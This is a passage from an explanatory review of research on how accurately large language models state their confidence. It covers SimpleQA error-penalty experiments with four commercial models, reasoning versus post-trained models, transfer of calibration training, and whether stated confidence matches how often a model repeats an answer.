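Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea by giving four commercial models from 2025 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The first three columns of figures, calculated from the published scores, show what the models did when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The last two show the score when an error loses 1 point, first when the model isn't told about the penalty and then when it is.

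| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, not told | Score, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored better once they knew about the penalty, and they declined more often as the stated target rose, but not nearly often enough. At targets of 75% and 90%, where the penalties for an error were 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score at the 75% target means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. A calibrated model that answered only when its confidence was above 75% would, on average, have been right more than 75% of the time.

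This was an illustration, not a controlled comparison of the four models, which ran at their default settings. SimpleQA also exaggerates overconfidence somewhat, because its questions were chosen from those that earlier OpenAI models got wrong, and newer models may make some of the same mistakes.

The same article shows how ranking models by accuracy alone rewards guessing over abstaining. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, yet it is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. When the prompt asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini.

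None of the nine release reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked included calibration figures, but laboratories could calculate them without new benchmarks. A calibration score requires a confidence level and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and most existing short-answer benchmarks already provide the mark.

### Does ordinary reasoning training help?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, state their confidence more accurately than ordinary post-trained models. This was not an obvious result, because developers train reasoning models mainly to get answers right. The study compared six reasoning models with ordinary ones built on the same four language models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Every model answered 1,000 questions from each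 of six question sets and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

On TriviaQA, the post-trained Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.129, while the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042 with nearly the same accuracy. Qwen2.5 chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range. On NonambigQA, another factual question set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart but still had a lower ECE.

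Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to what they call slow thinking, in which a model checks its answer, considers alternatives and backtracks. When they cut the reasoning off at different points and asked for a confidence estimate, calibration improved steadily with more reasoning in the reasoning models but not in ordinary models. Removing the alternatives and revisions from the reasoning made calibration significantly worse, and ordinary models improved when the prompt included examples of slow thinking. Asking a model to reason about its own confidence helped much less.

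Some of this evidence is unreliable because the paper prints the same 16 results, to three decimal places, for QwQ and for Qwen3 in its thinking mode. One set is almost certainly a copy of the other. The error could affect six of the 36 comparisons, and it weakens the most informative one, in which the same Qwen3 model answers with its thinking mode on and off.

The improvement is also measured against models that were already overconfident. On NonambigQA, the reasoning models still had ECEs of 0.195 to 0.288. Their Brier scores were at most 0.01 better than they would have been if each model had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, and some were worse. R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

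According to Damani and colleagues' summary, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so with deeper reasoning, although examining their own reasoning can help. The overconfidence is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' results, since a model can be better calibrated than an ordinary assistant and still be overconfident. But the finding that deeper reasoning can make it worse conflicts with the steady improvement Yoon and colleagues saw as reasoning continued.

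The RLVR model in Damani and colleagues' experiment also seems to contradict Yoon and colleagues' results, because it stated near-certainty on everything. But it wrote only about 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, which leaves little room for checking and backtracking. Rewarding correctness does not train a model to state its confidence accurately. Long reasoning may still help by producing evidence, such as a failed check or a plausible rival answer, that the model can use when asked for its confidence. Yoon and colleagues compared finished models whose training differed in many ways, so their results cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the longer text.

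### Ordinary post-training changes the number but adds little information

Ordinary instruction tuning raises stated confidence too, and sometimes this looks like better calibration. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, post-training raised both average stated confidence and the ECE of option probabilities, but it lowered the ECE of stated confidence in six.

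After post-training, Llama stated about 90% confidence whatever the difficulty of the questions, so its ECE was low wherever its accuracy happened to be near 90%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the base model stated an average confidence of 49% and got 82% right. The post-trained model stated 90% with the same accuracy, so ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. On MMLU, which is harder, the post-trained model stated 92% and got 68% right, and ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.237. On a third set, it stated 91% and got 76% right.

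Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training worsened the calibration of written percentages in every pair of models, but they asked for the model's confidence in all four options of each question. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model preferred. That option is usually right on these benchmarks, so a general rise in confidence often reduced the calibration error.

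### How well the skill transfers

A scoring rule gives a model an incentive to be calibrated on its training questions but not on other kinds of question, just as log-loss produces calibration only to the text a model was trained on. In Damani and colleagues' results, a model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.03 on that dataset and 0.21 on the six other question sets. A model trained on mathematics went from 0.10 to 0.25 on non-mathematical questions. The ECEs of 0.21 and 0.25 were still much better than the base model's, at 0.40 and 0.45.

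After training on HotpotQA, discrimination transferred better than calibration, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the training task and 0.68 on other tasks. Much of the calibration error on unfamiliar questions therefore seems to come from the scale of the confidence scores, and a developer could reduce it by rescaling them with some labelled questions from the new task. Discrimination transferred less well after training on mathematics, with AUROC falling from 0.67 on the training task to 0.60 on other tasks.

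Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons why the combined reward transfers better than a separate classifier. The model reasons about its uncertainty in words, it uses the same network for the answer and the confidence, and its confidence has to adjust as its accuracy improves during training. They tested only the first. Removing the written analysis raised the ECE on the other sets from 0.21 to 0.26, close to the classifier's 0.24, so the analysis might account for most of the advantage on that measure.

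The checker used in training can also limit transfer, because the model learns to predict whether that checker will accept its answer. An exact string match rejects some right answers because of their wording, so a model trained with it would learn to state lower confidence than it should when a more lenient judge marks its answers. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that marking errors can affect confidence in this way.

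### Does stated confidence agree with answer frequency?

There is no reason to expect a model's stated confidence to match its answer frequency after this training. The combined reward is highest when the model always gives its most likely answer and states that answer's true chance of being correct. A fully trained model might therefore name the same person in all 50 samples and say each time that it is 60% sure. Its stated confidence would be calibrated, but its answer frequency of 100% would be badly overconfident. The correctness part of the reward sharpens the distribution of answers as in plain RLVR, and the Brier part affects only the stated confidence.

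Damani and colleagues also sampled several responses to each question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar question sets they were often higher, so the model gave high confidence to contradictory answers, though it did so less than the RLVR model.

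Stated confidences can total 100% without matching how often the model gives each answer. For example, a model might state 50% confidence in each of two answers but give one in nine samples out of ten and the other in the tenth. A direct test would compare stated confidence with answer frequency on each question, before and after training with the reward, and then check which better predicts the right answers.

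Results from the four commercial models suggest that repeated answers contain information that a model does not use when deciding whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent, counting an inconsistent pair as "I don't know". With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55, with smaller gains for the other two. Models that already fully accounted for their uncertainty would have gained little from a second attempt.
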